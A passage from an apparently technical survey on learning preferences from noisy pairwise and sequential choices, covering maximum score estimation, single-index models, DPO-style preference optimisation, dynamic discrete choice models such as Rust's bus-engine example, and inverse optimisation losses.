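With few repetitions, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose that in ten choices of each kind, she avoids the junction 4 times when the alternative saves 20 minutes, but 7 times when it saves 25. No positive weights predict both majorities. Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, proposed in 1975, picks the weights that correctly predict the largest number of individual choices:

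ŵ = the w of length 1 that maximises Σ yₙ sgn(w·xₙ)

Here yₙ is +1 if she took the first option in choice n and −1 if she took the second, and sgn is the sign function. If the ratio w_J/w_T is below 2, the quicker route is better in both cases, which correctly predicts 6 + 3 = 9 of her 20 choices. A ratio between 2 and 2.5 correctly predicts 4 + 3 = 7, and a higher ratio correctly predicts 4 + 7 = 11, so the estimate is a ratio above 2.5.

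The data can narrow the direction to a single point only if the features vary separately and at least one varies continuously over a wide range. If every route that saves ten minutes also passes one additional dangerous junction, all the lines coincide. With a finite list of choices, some range of directions normally remains, which *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) calls the finite sample identified set. The feature's range must be wide enough to include the point where her preference switches. If no route saved more than 15 minutes, she would usually avoid the junction, and the learner would find out only that w_J is more than 1.5 times w_T. Manski and Thompson's sufficient condition is that one feature can take any value, however large, whatever the values of the others.

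If she takes each route exactly half the time when choosing between 20 minutes and the junction, and small errors in both directions are possible, then w_J is exactly twice w_T. The maximum score estimator doesn't use this tie, because either prediction is right half the time. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) points out this gap. The gap matters most when the features take only a few values and the majority choices leave a wide range of possible weights.

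The median restriction can fail too. If drivers systematically underestimate delays on main roads, the learner will mistake this for a preference for main roads. The learner can correct for a bias if it knows the bias's size, because Manski and Thompson's method also works with a threshold other than one half. For example, habit might make the commuter take her usual road 60% of the time when both roads are equally good. A learner that knows this figure can infer from a 55% share for the usual road that the other road is better.

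Manski and Thompson compared maximum score with a logistic model in simulations where the size of the noise depended on a feature. In one design, the noise grew so fast that, as an option improved, the chance of choosing it rose and then fell back towards one half. They ran 1,000 trials for each design, with 25 to 400 choices per trial. The bias of the logistic estimates varied greatly with the pattern of the noise and the typical value of the feature. This bias was very close to what unlimited data would give, so collecting more choices would not have removed it.

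### Why maximum score needs so much data

Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many choices. For most estimators the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and the same improvement takes 100 times as many.

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose a candidate direction is wrong by a small angle δ. Its predictions differ from those of the true direction only when the two options are almost equally good, which happens in a share of the data proportional to δ. In those choices, the person takes the better option only slightly more than half the time, by a margin that is also proportional to δ. The wrong direction therefore lowers the expected share of correct predictions by about δ². Chance moves the difference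 between the two directions' shares by about √(δ/n), because only about nδ of the n choices contribute to it. The learner can reject the wrong direction once δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens when δ is larger than about n^(−1/3).

*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) attributes the slow rate to the score being a step function, which jumps whenever a change in the weights reverses a prediction. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the step with a smooth curve that gets steeper as the data accumulate. If the curve were fixed, the estimates would not converge to the right weights, as he explains in *The ET Interview* (2024). If the curve is the cumulative normal distribution, the error shrinks like n^(−2/5), according to *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020), so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many choices.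 With smoother data and a suitable curve, the rate can get close to n^(−1/2).

The gain comes from an additional assumption, that the choice probabilities and the feature distribution change smoothly. In this sense, *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) is right to attribute the cube-root rate to the median restriction rather than to the estimator. Smoothing also makes the estimation errors approximately normal, so researchers can compute ordinary confidence intervals. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) explains that for the unsmoothed estimator, the usual way of measuring uncertainty, resampling the data many times, can give erratic results.

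Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, replace the step function with a strictly concave one, whose single peak a computer can find easily. They give conditions under which the estimated weights converge to the right ones at the full n^(−1/2) rate, but describe those conditions as nontrivial. The logistic likelihood is also strictly concave when the features vary separately, yet Manski and Thompson's simulations show that it can do badly when the noise varies with the features.

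### Matching frequencies

If the noise is independent of the features, the size of a majority becomes informative again. The probability that the person takes the first option is then

P = F(w·x)

where F is an unknown increasing function, the same for every pair of options. Economists call w·x the index and this a single-index model, because the features affect the choice only through that one number. Two pairs of options with the same choice frequency must then have the same difference in value.

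The learner can use this to measure, in minutes, how much the commuter wants to avoid the junction. It offers her pairs of routes that differ only in time, and increases the difference until she takes the quicker route 95% of the time. Since she also avoids the junction 95% of the time when all else is equal, saving that many minutes must matter as much to her as avoiding the junction. She would reach 95% at 19.5 minutes if her noise were normal, at 21.2 minutes if it were logistic and at 25.1 minutes if it were Laplace. The first section calculated these same values by assuming each shape, but now the learner can find the right value by observation. How often she chooses the quicker route at each time saving also gives F, in units of minutes.

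As with an unknown β, the learner needs a normalisation to fix the unit of value. If the commuter may have a general leaning, such as towards the first road on the list, the learner also has to fix the value of F at zero, because F could otherwise absorb that leaning. The learner needs a feature that varies continuously, which Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2018), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call crucial. If it knows just that she takes a 10-minute saving 80% of the time and a 30-minute saving 98% of the time, it can conclude only that the junction is worth between 10 and 30 minutes. The feature must also vary over a wide enough range. If no route saves more than 15 minutes, she may never take the saving 95% of the time.

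Leaving F unknown also allows for some differences between people. The previous section's two commuters share a reward but are not equally careful, so no single logistic curve fits their pooled choices. Those choices still follow an increasing function of the difference in value, as long as both commuters contribute equally to every kind of choice. Each commuter takes a 21.2-minute saving exactly as often as she avoids the junction, so the two frequencies are also equal in the pooled data.

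Matching fails if the noise depends on the options. The commuter in the earlier case has logistic noise and is twice as careful at the junction. Avoiding it is worth only 10.6 minutes to her, but she avoids it as often as she takes a saving of 21.2 minutes. The learner can detect this by also asking her to choose directly between minutes and the junction. If she is indifferent at 10.6 minutes but matching frequencies gives 21.2, the noise depends on the options. The median restriction is enough to interpret the direct choice.

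When independence does hold, Aaron Han's 1987 estimator makes much better use of the data than maximum score. It pairs an occasion on which the person chose the first option with one on which she chose the second, and picks the weights that most often make the index higher when she chose the first option. Its error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Kallus (2025) explains in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that maximum score tests the index only against zero, where it has to find a sudden jump, whereas Han's method tests it against many thresholds and so averages the jumps out.

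### Twenty minutes or the junction

Without a known noise shape, the 80% and the 95% don't settle whether the commuter would rather save twenty minutes or avoid the junction.

| What the learner assumes about the noise | What the 80% and 95% imply about w_J / w_T | What would settle the trade-off | Error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shape, such as logistic | It is 2.12 | Nothing more is needed | n^(−1/2) |
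| Unknown shape, independent of the options | It is more than 1 | A direct choice, or frequencies for other time savings | n^(−1/2) |
| Median zero only | It is positive | A direct choice | n^(−1/3), or faster with smoothing |

Asking her to choose between the two settles the question under every assumption in the table. For example, if she is twice as careful only in choices about the junction, avoiding it is worth 1.47 units and twenty minutes are worth 2.77. In the direct choice, she then takes the quicker route 66% of the time if β is 0.5, 79% if it is 1 and 93% if it is 2. The learner doesn't need to know β for this choice, because she takes the quicker route more than half the time at all three values.

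Closer choices need more repetitions. If she avoids the junction 69% of the time, as she would under Laplace noise in the original example, about 30 choices put her majority two standard errors above one half. If she avoids it 54% of the time, as under logistic noise, this takes about 540 choices. Matching frequencies would take even more here, because under logistic noise she takes a twenty-minute saving 94.1% of the time, and distinguishing that from 95% to the same standard takes about 2,800 choices. If the learner knows the trade-off in advance, a direct question is therefore safer and takes fewer choices, but the single-index model is more useful when the learner has to predict many trade-offs from a varied record.

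### Comparisons of language-model responses

The largest current use of choices between two options is training language models. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. These data are comparisons rather than demonstrations, because the rater judges responses instead of writing one. Developers usually fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options, with each response's score in place of its value.

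*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes this fit when the model is false. With unlimited data, the fit finds the scores whose predicted probabilities have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. The scores can therefore depend on which pairs the raters compared.

The values inferred from the commuter's choices can depend on which routes she compares. Suppose three routes differ only in travel time, with one saving 10 minutes and another 20 compared with the slowest. If her noise is normal and each ten minutes are worth 0.842 units, she prefers the 10-minute saving to none 80% of the time, the 20-minute saving to the 10-minute one 80% of the time, and the 20-minute saving to none 95.4% of the time. If the data include only the two 80% comparisons, the Bradley–Terry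 scores value the second ten minutes as much as the first. If every comparison involves the slowest route, the second ten minutes appear to be worth 18% more than the first. Both fits match their data perfectly, so the error can't be detected from either one. With all three comparisons, the model would no longer fit, because the two 80% rates would imply that she prefers the 20-minute saving to none 94.1% of the time instead of 95.4%.

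Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two separate sources and are paired at random. A developer can arrange this by having one program write good responses and another write bad ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, that of the good program producing it and that of the bad program producing it. The score therefore measures a difference between the two programs, which may not be the strength of anybody's preference.

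Kallus keeps the assumption that a rater's choice depends on a difference in reward but replaces the logistic function with an unknown increasing one, usually called the link function. His aim is to learn a policy, here the language model itself, that earns the highest average reward while staying within a set distance of a reference model. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy π* satisfies

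r(x,y) = c ln[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + λ(x)

where x is now the prompt, y a response, π_ref the reference model, c a positive constant and λ(x) a term that depends only on the prompt. The term λ(x) cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the unknown link absorbs c. What remains is a single-index model whose index comes directly from the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard training method, uses the same index but assumes that the link is logistic.

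The index no longer has to be a weighted sum of features, so the learner has to identify it from how reward differences add up. Among any three responses, the difference in reward between the first and the third is the sum of the other two differences. If the learner stretched some differences more than others to suit a different link, the sums would fail. Given enough triples of responses, with differences of every size, the only change that preserves the sums is multiplying every difference by the same constant. The limit on the distance from the reference model then fixes that constant.

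Kallus's guarantees also require that the policies considered include the best one, that the data cover the responses the reference model would give, and that the noise is independent of the prompt and the responses. Independence would fail if, for example, raters judged long mathematical answers less reliably than short jokes. He considers requiring only that the noise have a median of zero, but then any two rewards that agree on which response is better fit the data equally well. For a model as flexible as a neural network, this leaves far too many possible rewards.

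He develops three ways to fit the policy:

- PSPO finds the best-fitting increasing link for every candidate policy. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate, and its objective is hard to optimise.
- OSPO estimates the link by a separate regression of the raters' choices on the index. Errors in this regression have only a second-order effect on the policy, whose error shrinks almost like n^(−1/2) for simple sets of policies and more slowly for complex ones.
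- RSPO extends Han's method of comparing pairs of choices. It needs no estimate of the link, but its guaranteed rate can be much slower. For one complex set of policies, it is about n^(−1/12) against n^(−1/4) for OSPO.

In Kallus's simulations, the true link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as if half the raters leaned towards the first response and half towards the second. Each of the 1,000 runs used 1,000 comparisons. Without a shift, the link was logistic and every method did well. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse. RSPO did too, because the version Kallus could run replaces its step function with a logistic curve. His theorem does not cover that version. PSPO scored lower overall but changed little, and OSPO did best at every shift.

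Kallus also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons of responses to 5,000 prompts. The pattern was similar, except that PSPO and OSPO became unstable and RSPO was the steadiest of his methods. He ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. A second program scored the responses and the simulated link turned the scores into choices, so no human judged them. The experiments are good evidence that a wrong link can harm DPO, but they don't show how far real raters depart from the logistic curve.

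### Learning from the sign alone

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) extends the idea behind maximum score to tasks with many steps, such as making a simulated robot run. Its algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and runs both the old and the new policy. In each of N comparisons, a rater compares a batch of runs from one policy with a batch from the other. If the new policy wins the majority, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite direction. It never estimates how much better one policy is, so it doesn't need the link.

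Zhang and Ying assume that the link is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero, and that a policy's value changes smoothly with its parameters. They prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change can improve at first order, though a very different policy may still be better. Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining slope of the value is at most of the order

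√d × ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε )

Here d is the number of parameters, H is the number of steps in a run, T is the number of updates, and σ′(0) is the slope of the link at zero, which is higher for more discerning raters. The last term, ε, is the smallest difference in value that the rater's comparisons can reliably detect.

That term is there because a policy can win most comparisons and still have the lower average. Suppose a new policy beats the old one by 1 unit in 60% of runs and loses by 10 units in the rest. It is worse by 3.4 units on average, but a careful rater who sees one run from each will usually prefer the new policy. If raters instead compare the average quality of batches of D runs, ε shrinks like 1/√D. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch accurately.

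They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with simulated raters whose link was either logistic or linear. Their earlier method, ZPG, is similar but assumes a logistic link to estimate the size of each difference.

| Average final return | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
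| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO, updated during training | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

When the link was logistic, ZPG did slightly better, as expected, since its assumption about the link was correct. When the link was linear, ZPG's return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50 on each. Each update in the experiments used one comparison between two single runs, although the guarantee requires many comparisons between large batches. Zhang and Ying explain that this was enough because the robots' movements were almost deterministic, so a single run was a good guide to a policy's average return. Sign-SZPO produces a policy but doesn't estimate the reward, so a robot with a different body or task would need new comparisons.

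## What changes when the choices form a sequence?

The methods in the previous section mostly treat each choice on its own. The noise distribution then affects only how the learner converts choice frequencies into differences in value. In a sequence, the values may also depend on the noise distribution.

This happens in dynamic discrete choice models, where the noise consists of shocks to the person's payoff that only she can see. The commuter may take the slower road today because she has a parcel to drop off there. She doesn't yet know what reasons she will have tomorrow, but she knows she will be able to act on them, so she values having both roads available. How much she values this depends on the distribution of the shocks.

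Buchholz and colleagues point out that for one-off choices, a flexible enough reward may reproduce any pattern even if the assumed noise distribution is wrong. In a sequence of choices, the distribution also describes what the person expects from the future, so choosing a distribution for convenience changes the model of the person.

### The value of choosing later

Suppose the commuter will choose between two roads tomorrow, and let η be the shock to the second road minus the shock to the first. If the roads are equally good on average, being able to switch to the second gains her η when η is positive and nothing otherwise, so the option is worth the average of max(η, 0). If the second road is worse by d on average, the option is worth the average of max(η − d, 0). The table gives both values for shock differences with a standard deviation of 1, where d is set so that she takes the second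 road 5% of the time.

| Distribution of η | Value of the option if the roads are equally good | d if she takes the second road 5% of the time | Value of the option in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.399 | 1.645 | 0.021 |
| Logistic | 0.382 | 1.623 | 0.028 |
| Laplace | 0.354 | 1.628 | 0.035 |

The three shapes give almost the same estimate of how much worse the second road is, but very different values for having that road available. Laplace shocks give the lowest value when the roads are equally good and the highest when she rarely takes the second one, so changing the units cannot make the rows match. A rarely used option gets its value from large shocks, which is where the shapes differ most.

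These amounts add up over time. Suppose someone offers the commuter a payment to permanently give up one of two equally good roads, starting tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, her loss is nine times the value in the table, for a total of 3.59 under normal shocks, 3.44 under logistic shocks and 3.18 under Laplace shocks. If she would accept half the time, the payment is worth exactly as much to her as the lost choices under any symmetric distribution, but the learner can't say how much that is without knowing the distribution's shape. For the same reason, maximum score doesn't carry over directly. The option she chooses more than half the time still has the higher value, but that value now depends on the unknown distribution.

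The Boltzmann model in which Q accounts for future noise has the same feature. Its smoothed maximum exceeds the common value of two equally good options by ln 2/β, which is 0.382 when the shock difference has a standard deviation of 1. A learner using this model therefore assumes that the logistic row of the table applies at every future step.

### Rust's bus engines

Economists often test new methods on John Rust's 1987 model of a bus company. In each period, a manager decides whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it. The economist sees the mileage since the last replacement, sorted into 90 intervals, but not the other things that affect the manager's costs. Each period, an engine's mileage stays in the same interval or moves up by one or two, and a replaced engine starts again in the first.

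*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2023) uses a version with extreme-value (Gumbel) shocks, so η is logistic. A replacement costs 5.0727 units, maintenance costs 0.002293 units per interval of mileage, and the discount factor is 0.999. Even in the last interval, a new engine saves only about 0.2 units of maintenance in the current period. A manager who ignored the future would replace 0.76% of the engines there, hardly more than the 0.62% in the first interval. Mileage matters to a forward-looking manager mainly because of later costs, which depend on when the manager expects to replace the engine and therefore on future shocks.

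A learner who knows the exact replacement probabilities and assumes extreme-value shocks recovers both costs exactly. Engines in the first interval give an idea of what other shapes for the shock distribution would imply. A new engine would also start in that interval, so replacing one of these engines doesn't affect the future, and the decision works like a one-off choice.

The learner still has to fix the unit of value. *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) does this by requiring above-median shocks to contribute ln 2 = 0.693 to the average shock, as they do in the logistic distribution. If the shocks are symmetric, a choice between two equally good options is then worth 0.693, whatever the shape of the distribution. A replacement rate of 0.62% then implies a replacement cost of about 4.34 units under normal shocks, 5.07 under logistic shocks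 and 6.08 under Laplace shocks.

Less familiar shock distributions allow much larger costs. The manager replaces one of these engines only when the shock in favour of replacement exceeds the cost. Such shocks occur 0.62% of the time, so they contribute at least 0.0062 times the cost to the fixed total of 0.693. This constraint alone rules out only costs above about 111.

### What 90 probabilities leave open

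The other 89 replacement probabilities narrow the range, but Norets and Tang prove that they can't reduce it to a point. They assume that the shocks have mean zero, don't depend on mileage and are independent from one period to the next. For each observed state k, let p_k be the probability of the first action and δ_k the cutoff that η falls below with probability p_k, so F(δ_k) = p_k. Let e_k be the contribution to the mean of η from values above δ_k. Norets and Tang show that the unknown distribution enters the model's equations only through δ_k and e_k.

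Not every list of cutoffs and contributions comes from a real distribution. If δ_k is the higher of two neighbouring cutoffs and δ_j the lower, the values of η between them must have an average that also lies between them:

δ_j < (e_j − e_k) / (p_k − p_j) < δ_k

Two similar conditions cover values beyond the highest and lowest cutoffs. A reward belongs to the identified set exactly when some list of δs and es satisfies these inequalities and the equations for the person's values. For a given reward, a computer can check this by linear programming, a standard method for problems whose conditions are all linear.

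More demonstrations make the estimates of the 90 probabilities more precise, but they don't add cutoffs. The shocks can bunch near either end of the gap between neighbouring cutoffs, which changes the value of future choices but not how often the manager replaces an engine in any interval.

Norets and Tang applied this to choice probabilities generated by Rust's model with extreme-value shocks. When they required maintenance costs to rise linearly with mileage, the identified set still included values five times as large as the true ones. Without that requirement, the set included payoffs that differed from the true ones by more than three orders of magnitude.

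Predictions of behaviour were much less uncertain. Norets and Tang asked how often the manager would replace engines if the buses accumulated mileage at a different rate, as they might on new routes. In most intervals, the assumed shock distribution made little difference, and the range of possible predictions was small compared with the sampling error in a dataset of realistic size. Predictions can be less uncertain than rewards because a larger reward comes with a different shock distribution that offsets it, and both carry over to the new routes.

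The factor of five applies to the costs relative to the size of the shocks. For a machine that plans maintenance without any shocks, multiplying both costs by five doesn't change the plan, but an error in the ratio between them would.

The restrictions here depend heavily on the shocks being independent of mileage. Norets and Tang expect that if the shocks could be distributed differently in every interval, the remaining restrictions would be too weak for practical use. A researcher who knows something about the size of the shocks can add that information. Norets and Tang show how to limit the distance between each δ_k and the corresponding logistic cutoff, then relax the limit to see how the conclusions change.

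### Variation that identifies the shocks

To identify a single reward, the learner needs more varied data or further restrictions on the reward. According to Norets and Shimizu, Victor Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that certain restrictions on the reward in each period make the shock distribution identifiable.

Others assume that some variables affect one part of the decision but not another, which is called an exclusion restriction. Buchholz and colleagues describe work by Chen in which these variables affect the current payoff but not what the person expects in the future. A one-day discount on engines would be an example if it didn't change what the person expected later prices to be. A larger discount makes replacement more attractive by a known amount without changing the value of the future. The learner can then use differences in the discount to trace out the shock distribution, much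 as it could use differences in time savings for the commuter's one-off choices.

Blevins (2014) allows people to choose continuous quantities as well as options from a list, and lets the shock distribution depend on some of the observed variables. He uses exclusion restrictions to identify both the payoffs and the shock distribution.

Buchholz and colleagues don't need an exclusion restriction. They assume two options, a known discount factor, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and shocks that are independent over time and of the observed state. Choice probabilities must also vary continuously over some interval. Let η again be the shock in favour of the second option, and let q(p) be the cutoff below which η has probability p. A person who takes the first option with probability p(x) in state x then has the cutoff q(p(x)). The cutoff equals the total advantage of the first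 option, now and later:

q(p(x)) = w·φ(x) − Σ γᵗ { E[S(p(xₜ)) | first option now] − E[S(p(xₜ)) | second option now] }

The sum runs over all future periods t = 1, 2, …, and xₜ is the state t periods ahead. The vector φ(x) is the difference in discounted feature totals between taking the first option now and taking the second. The learner can estimate φ(x) by following the record. S(p), the integral of q from 0 to p, accounts for the shocks the person will receive when she chooses the first option in the future. For two equally good options, the value of choosing later is −S(½), which is 0.399 for normal shocks with a standard deviation of 1.

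This equation has q on both sides, but the future choice probabilities are observable. Averaging over all states with the same current choice probability p leaves an equation in which q is the only unknown function. Like the equation for the value of a state, it is linear and recursive. Under a condition that the learner can test, it has one solution. The learner can find this solution by guessing q, computing the future term, updating q and repeating.

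The solution has the form q(p) = w·b(p), where b comes entirely from the data. Putting it back into the first equation gives

P(first option | x) = F(w·m(x))

where m(x) also comes from the data. The dynamic problem has become a single-index model, so the learner can estimate w with methods for one-off choices. Buchholz and colleagues use an estimator based on how steeply the choice probability changes with each entry of m(x).

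They simulated 1,000 to 4,000 choices at a time, with two costs that accumulated until the person reset them. With 4,000 choices, the estimates averaged −0.999 and −1.984, against true weights of −1 and −2, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.12. The simulated shocks had an extreme-value distribution, so the experiment shows that leaving the distribution's shape open works in a case where the usual assumption would also have worked. They also applied the method to New York taxi drivers deciding when to stop for the day.

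The method can't estimate the costs in Rust's bus-engine model, because it requires one entry of m(x) to vary continuously while the others stay fixed, and every feature in that model depends on mileage alone. Like other single-index methods, it also absorbs constants into the noise, so it wouldn't estimate a fixed replacement cost.

### A mixture of extreme-value distributions

Norets and Shimizu keep the convenient formulas of the extreme-value distribution but drop its fixed shape. They model the unknown density as a weighted sum of Gumbel densities with different positions and widths:

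f(ε) = Σ ω_k g(ε; μ_k, σ_k)

The weights ω_k add up to one. With enough components, such a mixture can approximate any sufficiently smooth density, and the formulas for choice probabilities and values remain explicit. If there are finitely many states, a finite mixture can also reproduce the choice probabilities of any shock distribution with a positive density and a finite mean. The guarantee of an exact match for the buses requires 182 components, but Norets and Shimizu say that a few usually give a good approximation.

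Norets and Shimizu estimate the mixture by Bayesian methods. The learner begins with a prior distribution over the rewards and over the number of components and their positions, widths and weights. A simulation then draws combinations of these in proportion to their posterior probability. In the test on the bus model, Norets and Shimizu treated the exact choice probabilities as observed frequencies, with the equivalent of 3 or 10 decisions per mileage interval. The draws moved through the set that Norets and Tang had computed, and concentrated more on it with 10 decisions than with 3.

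This agreement suggests that the computation is sound, but a concentrated cloud of draws can make the estimate look more precise than it is. All rewards in the identified set fit the choice probabilities equally well, so once those probabilities are known, how likely each reward looks relative to the others depends only on the prior. More demonstrations won't correct a poor prior within that set. Norets and Shimizu therefore also compute intervals for the whole identified set, and these intervals don't depend on the shape of the prior in large samples.

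The method's main practical advantage is handling more than two options, where the identified set is very difficult to compute directly. Norets and Shimizu apply it to Donna Gilleskie's 1998 model of doctor's visits and work absence during illness. Dropping the extreme-value assumption increased the uncertainty about the parameters and the predictions. When the shocks were simulated from a different distribution, the standard model could give misleading results, particularly when predicting behaviour under changed conditions.

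So the stable predictions for the buses don't justify assuming extreme-value shocks everywhere. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) also treats a wrong shock distribution as an important problem because it affects such predictions. The size of the effect depends on the model and the proposed change, so a researcher has to check each case.

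### Moving away from a reference distribution

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) provides a way to do this. The researcher chooses a reference distribution F*, usually the convenient one, and a number δ. In one version of the method, the researcher then considers every distribution F whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from F* is at most δ.

The method considers every pair of one of these distributions and a reward that together fit the data, and finds the lowest and highest values the prediction can take. In Rust's model, the prediction might be a replacement rate under new conditions. Each pair has to reproduce the observed replacement rates and satisfy the equations for the manager's values before and after the conditions change.

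Searching over all distributions sounds impossible, but for a given reward the problem reduces to a small one. The highest value of the prediction is generally the minimum, over a number c > 0 and a list of numbers λ, of

c log E*[ exp((k − λ·g)/c) ] + cδ + λ·P

Here k is the prediction as a function of the shocks, g lists the model's conditions, P contains the values those conditions must match, and E* is an average under the reference distribution. The number of unknowns depends on the number of conditions, not on how flexible F may be. A computer solves this problem for each candidate reward and searches for the one with the highest result. A similar formula gives the lowest prediction.

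When δ is very small and the model is well behaved, the range is approximately the original prediction plus or minus √(sδ), where s measures local sensitivity. As δ grows, the range approaches the full identified set for the prediction, under a condition on the reference distribution. In Christensen and Connault's example of a dynamic choice model, the range can extend further in one direction than in the other, which is a reason to look beyond very small δ. According to Norets and Shimizu, a 2023 version of the work illustrates the method with Rust's buses.

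To use the method, the analyst must judge how large δ should be. If the shock difference is logistic, a normal distribution with the same standard deviation has a divergence of 0.010 and a Laplace distribution has one of 0.024. A divergence of 0.010 can raise the probability of an event from 50% to 57%, or from 0.62% to about 2%. Fitting the observed frequencies rules out many such changes, but not for events that the data don't cover. Christensen and Connault warn that predictions about changed conditions often concern these events.

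### Reasons or mistakes

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same policy as Rust's model, so the Gumbel assumption enters it twice, in the formula for the current choice and in the smoothed maximum used to value later choices. Replacing the logistic curve in the first formula with an unknown one would leave the smoothed maximum unchanged. Norets and Tang's result also applies to the gridworlds on which researchers often test these methods, because gridworlds have finitely many states, provided each choice has two options.

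Recent work on learning from several environments still assumes a known noise distribution. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, connect the economists' models with inverse reinforcement learning, and also assume that the shock distribution is the same in every environment. Even with these assumptions, in data on US airlines entering routes, the interval for the best-measured payoff difference that depended on a rival was 52.7 units wide, while observed behaviour covered a range of 8.9. An unknown distribution would add to that uncertainty.

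But in inverse reinforcement learning the noise often stands for mistakes, and then future noise has a different value. Take the road that the commuter uses on 5% of mornings, with logistic noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If she uses it when she has a reason to, having it available is worth 0.028 units to her. If she uses it by mistake, each mistake leaves her 1.62 units worse off, so having the road available makes her worse off by an average of 0.081 units a morning. In Ramachandran and Amir's model the road's value is zero, because the person plans as if she would make no more mistakes.

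An unknown noise distribution is less of a problem if the commuter makes mistakes and correctly expects to make more. Future errors then bring her no reward of their own, so the term with S disappears from Buchholz and colleagues' equation, and the difference in value is w·φ(x). The learner can estimate φ(x) from the record without knowing why her choices vary. Maximum score and single-index methods therefore work with discounted feature totals in place of the features of a single choice, provided that the totals vary enough and the errors satisfy the usual conditions. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, too, the noise distribution affects only the current choice, although the difference in value is no longer a weighted sum.

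The maximum-entropy model doesn't have this advantage, even when researchers use it to describe mistakes. Its bonus for varied behaviour adds the same amount to the value of the future as Gumbel shocks would. If the person doesn't receive such a bonus, the learner will wrongly attribute some of her behaviour to a desire to keep options open.

All these models except Blevins's also assume that today's noise is independent of the observed state, and they all need some limit on how noise persists. Norets and Tang call the independence of shocks over time perhaps their strongest assumption, and say it seems hard to avoid. The assumption is doubtful for either kind of noise. A driver who is tired at one junction is probably still tired at the next, and a manager who hears a strange rattle in an engine will remember it next month.

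The difference between reasons and mistakes determined whether a ban on early doctor's visits would help people. It also matters if a machine that can't see the shocks takes over the decisions. When two options are equally good on average, the whole value of choosing later is lost if the person was responding to real reasons, and nothing is lost if she was only making mistakes.

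## Can fitting observed decisions by a loss function replace a noise distribution?

The methods so far use how often a person takes each action, even when they don't assume a shape for the noise. Inverse optimisation usually doesn't model action probabilities. The learner allows for some error in each recorded decision and looks for the cost whose optimal decisions best fit the record. The learner chooses a loss function instead of a noise distribution, and this function scores how badly a candidate cost fits each decision.

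Fitting by a loss function suits decisions about quantities. Suppose an office worker sets a thermostat that goes from 70 to 76 °F. Her setting x, measured in degrees above 70, lies between 0 and 6. Her cost is (x − θ)², where θ is her ideal temperature on the same scale, so her best setting is θ if the thermostat allows it and 6 if θ is higher. In general, the cost f(x,u,θ) also depends on a signal u that the learner can see, such as the weather, and θ can be a list of unknown numbers. The recorded decision y may differ from the best one.

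### Three ways to score a fit

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, compare three losses:

- The predictability loss is the squared distance between the recorded decision and the predicted one (the nearest, if several are optimal).
- The suboptimality loss is the value lost by the recorded decision, f(y,u,θ) − min f(x,u,θ), where the minimum is over all allowed x.
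- The first-order loss measures how far y violates the conditions for an optimum. At the optimum of a convex cost, no allowed move points downhill. The loss is the largest value of ∇f(y,u,θ)·(y − x) over all allowed x, which is the biggest saving that the slope at y seems to promise.

Suppose the office worker's recorded setting is 5.

| Candidate ideal θ | Predicted setting | Squared distance | Value lost | First-order violation |
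|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The last two candidates predict the same setting, so their predictions are equally far from the recorded setting. But stopping one degree short of the limit loses much more value for someone who wants 20 degrees than for someone who wants 8.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, when the cost is convex and the recorded decision is allowed, the first-order loss is at least as large as the suboptimality loss, which is at least γ/2 times the squared distance. The constant γ measures how strongly the cost curves, and is 2 for the thermostat. All three losses are zero exactly when the recorded decision is optimal, so they differ only when it is not.

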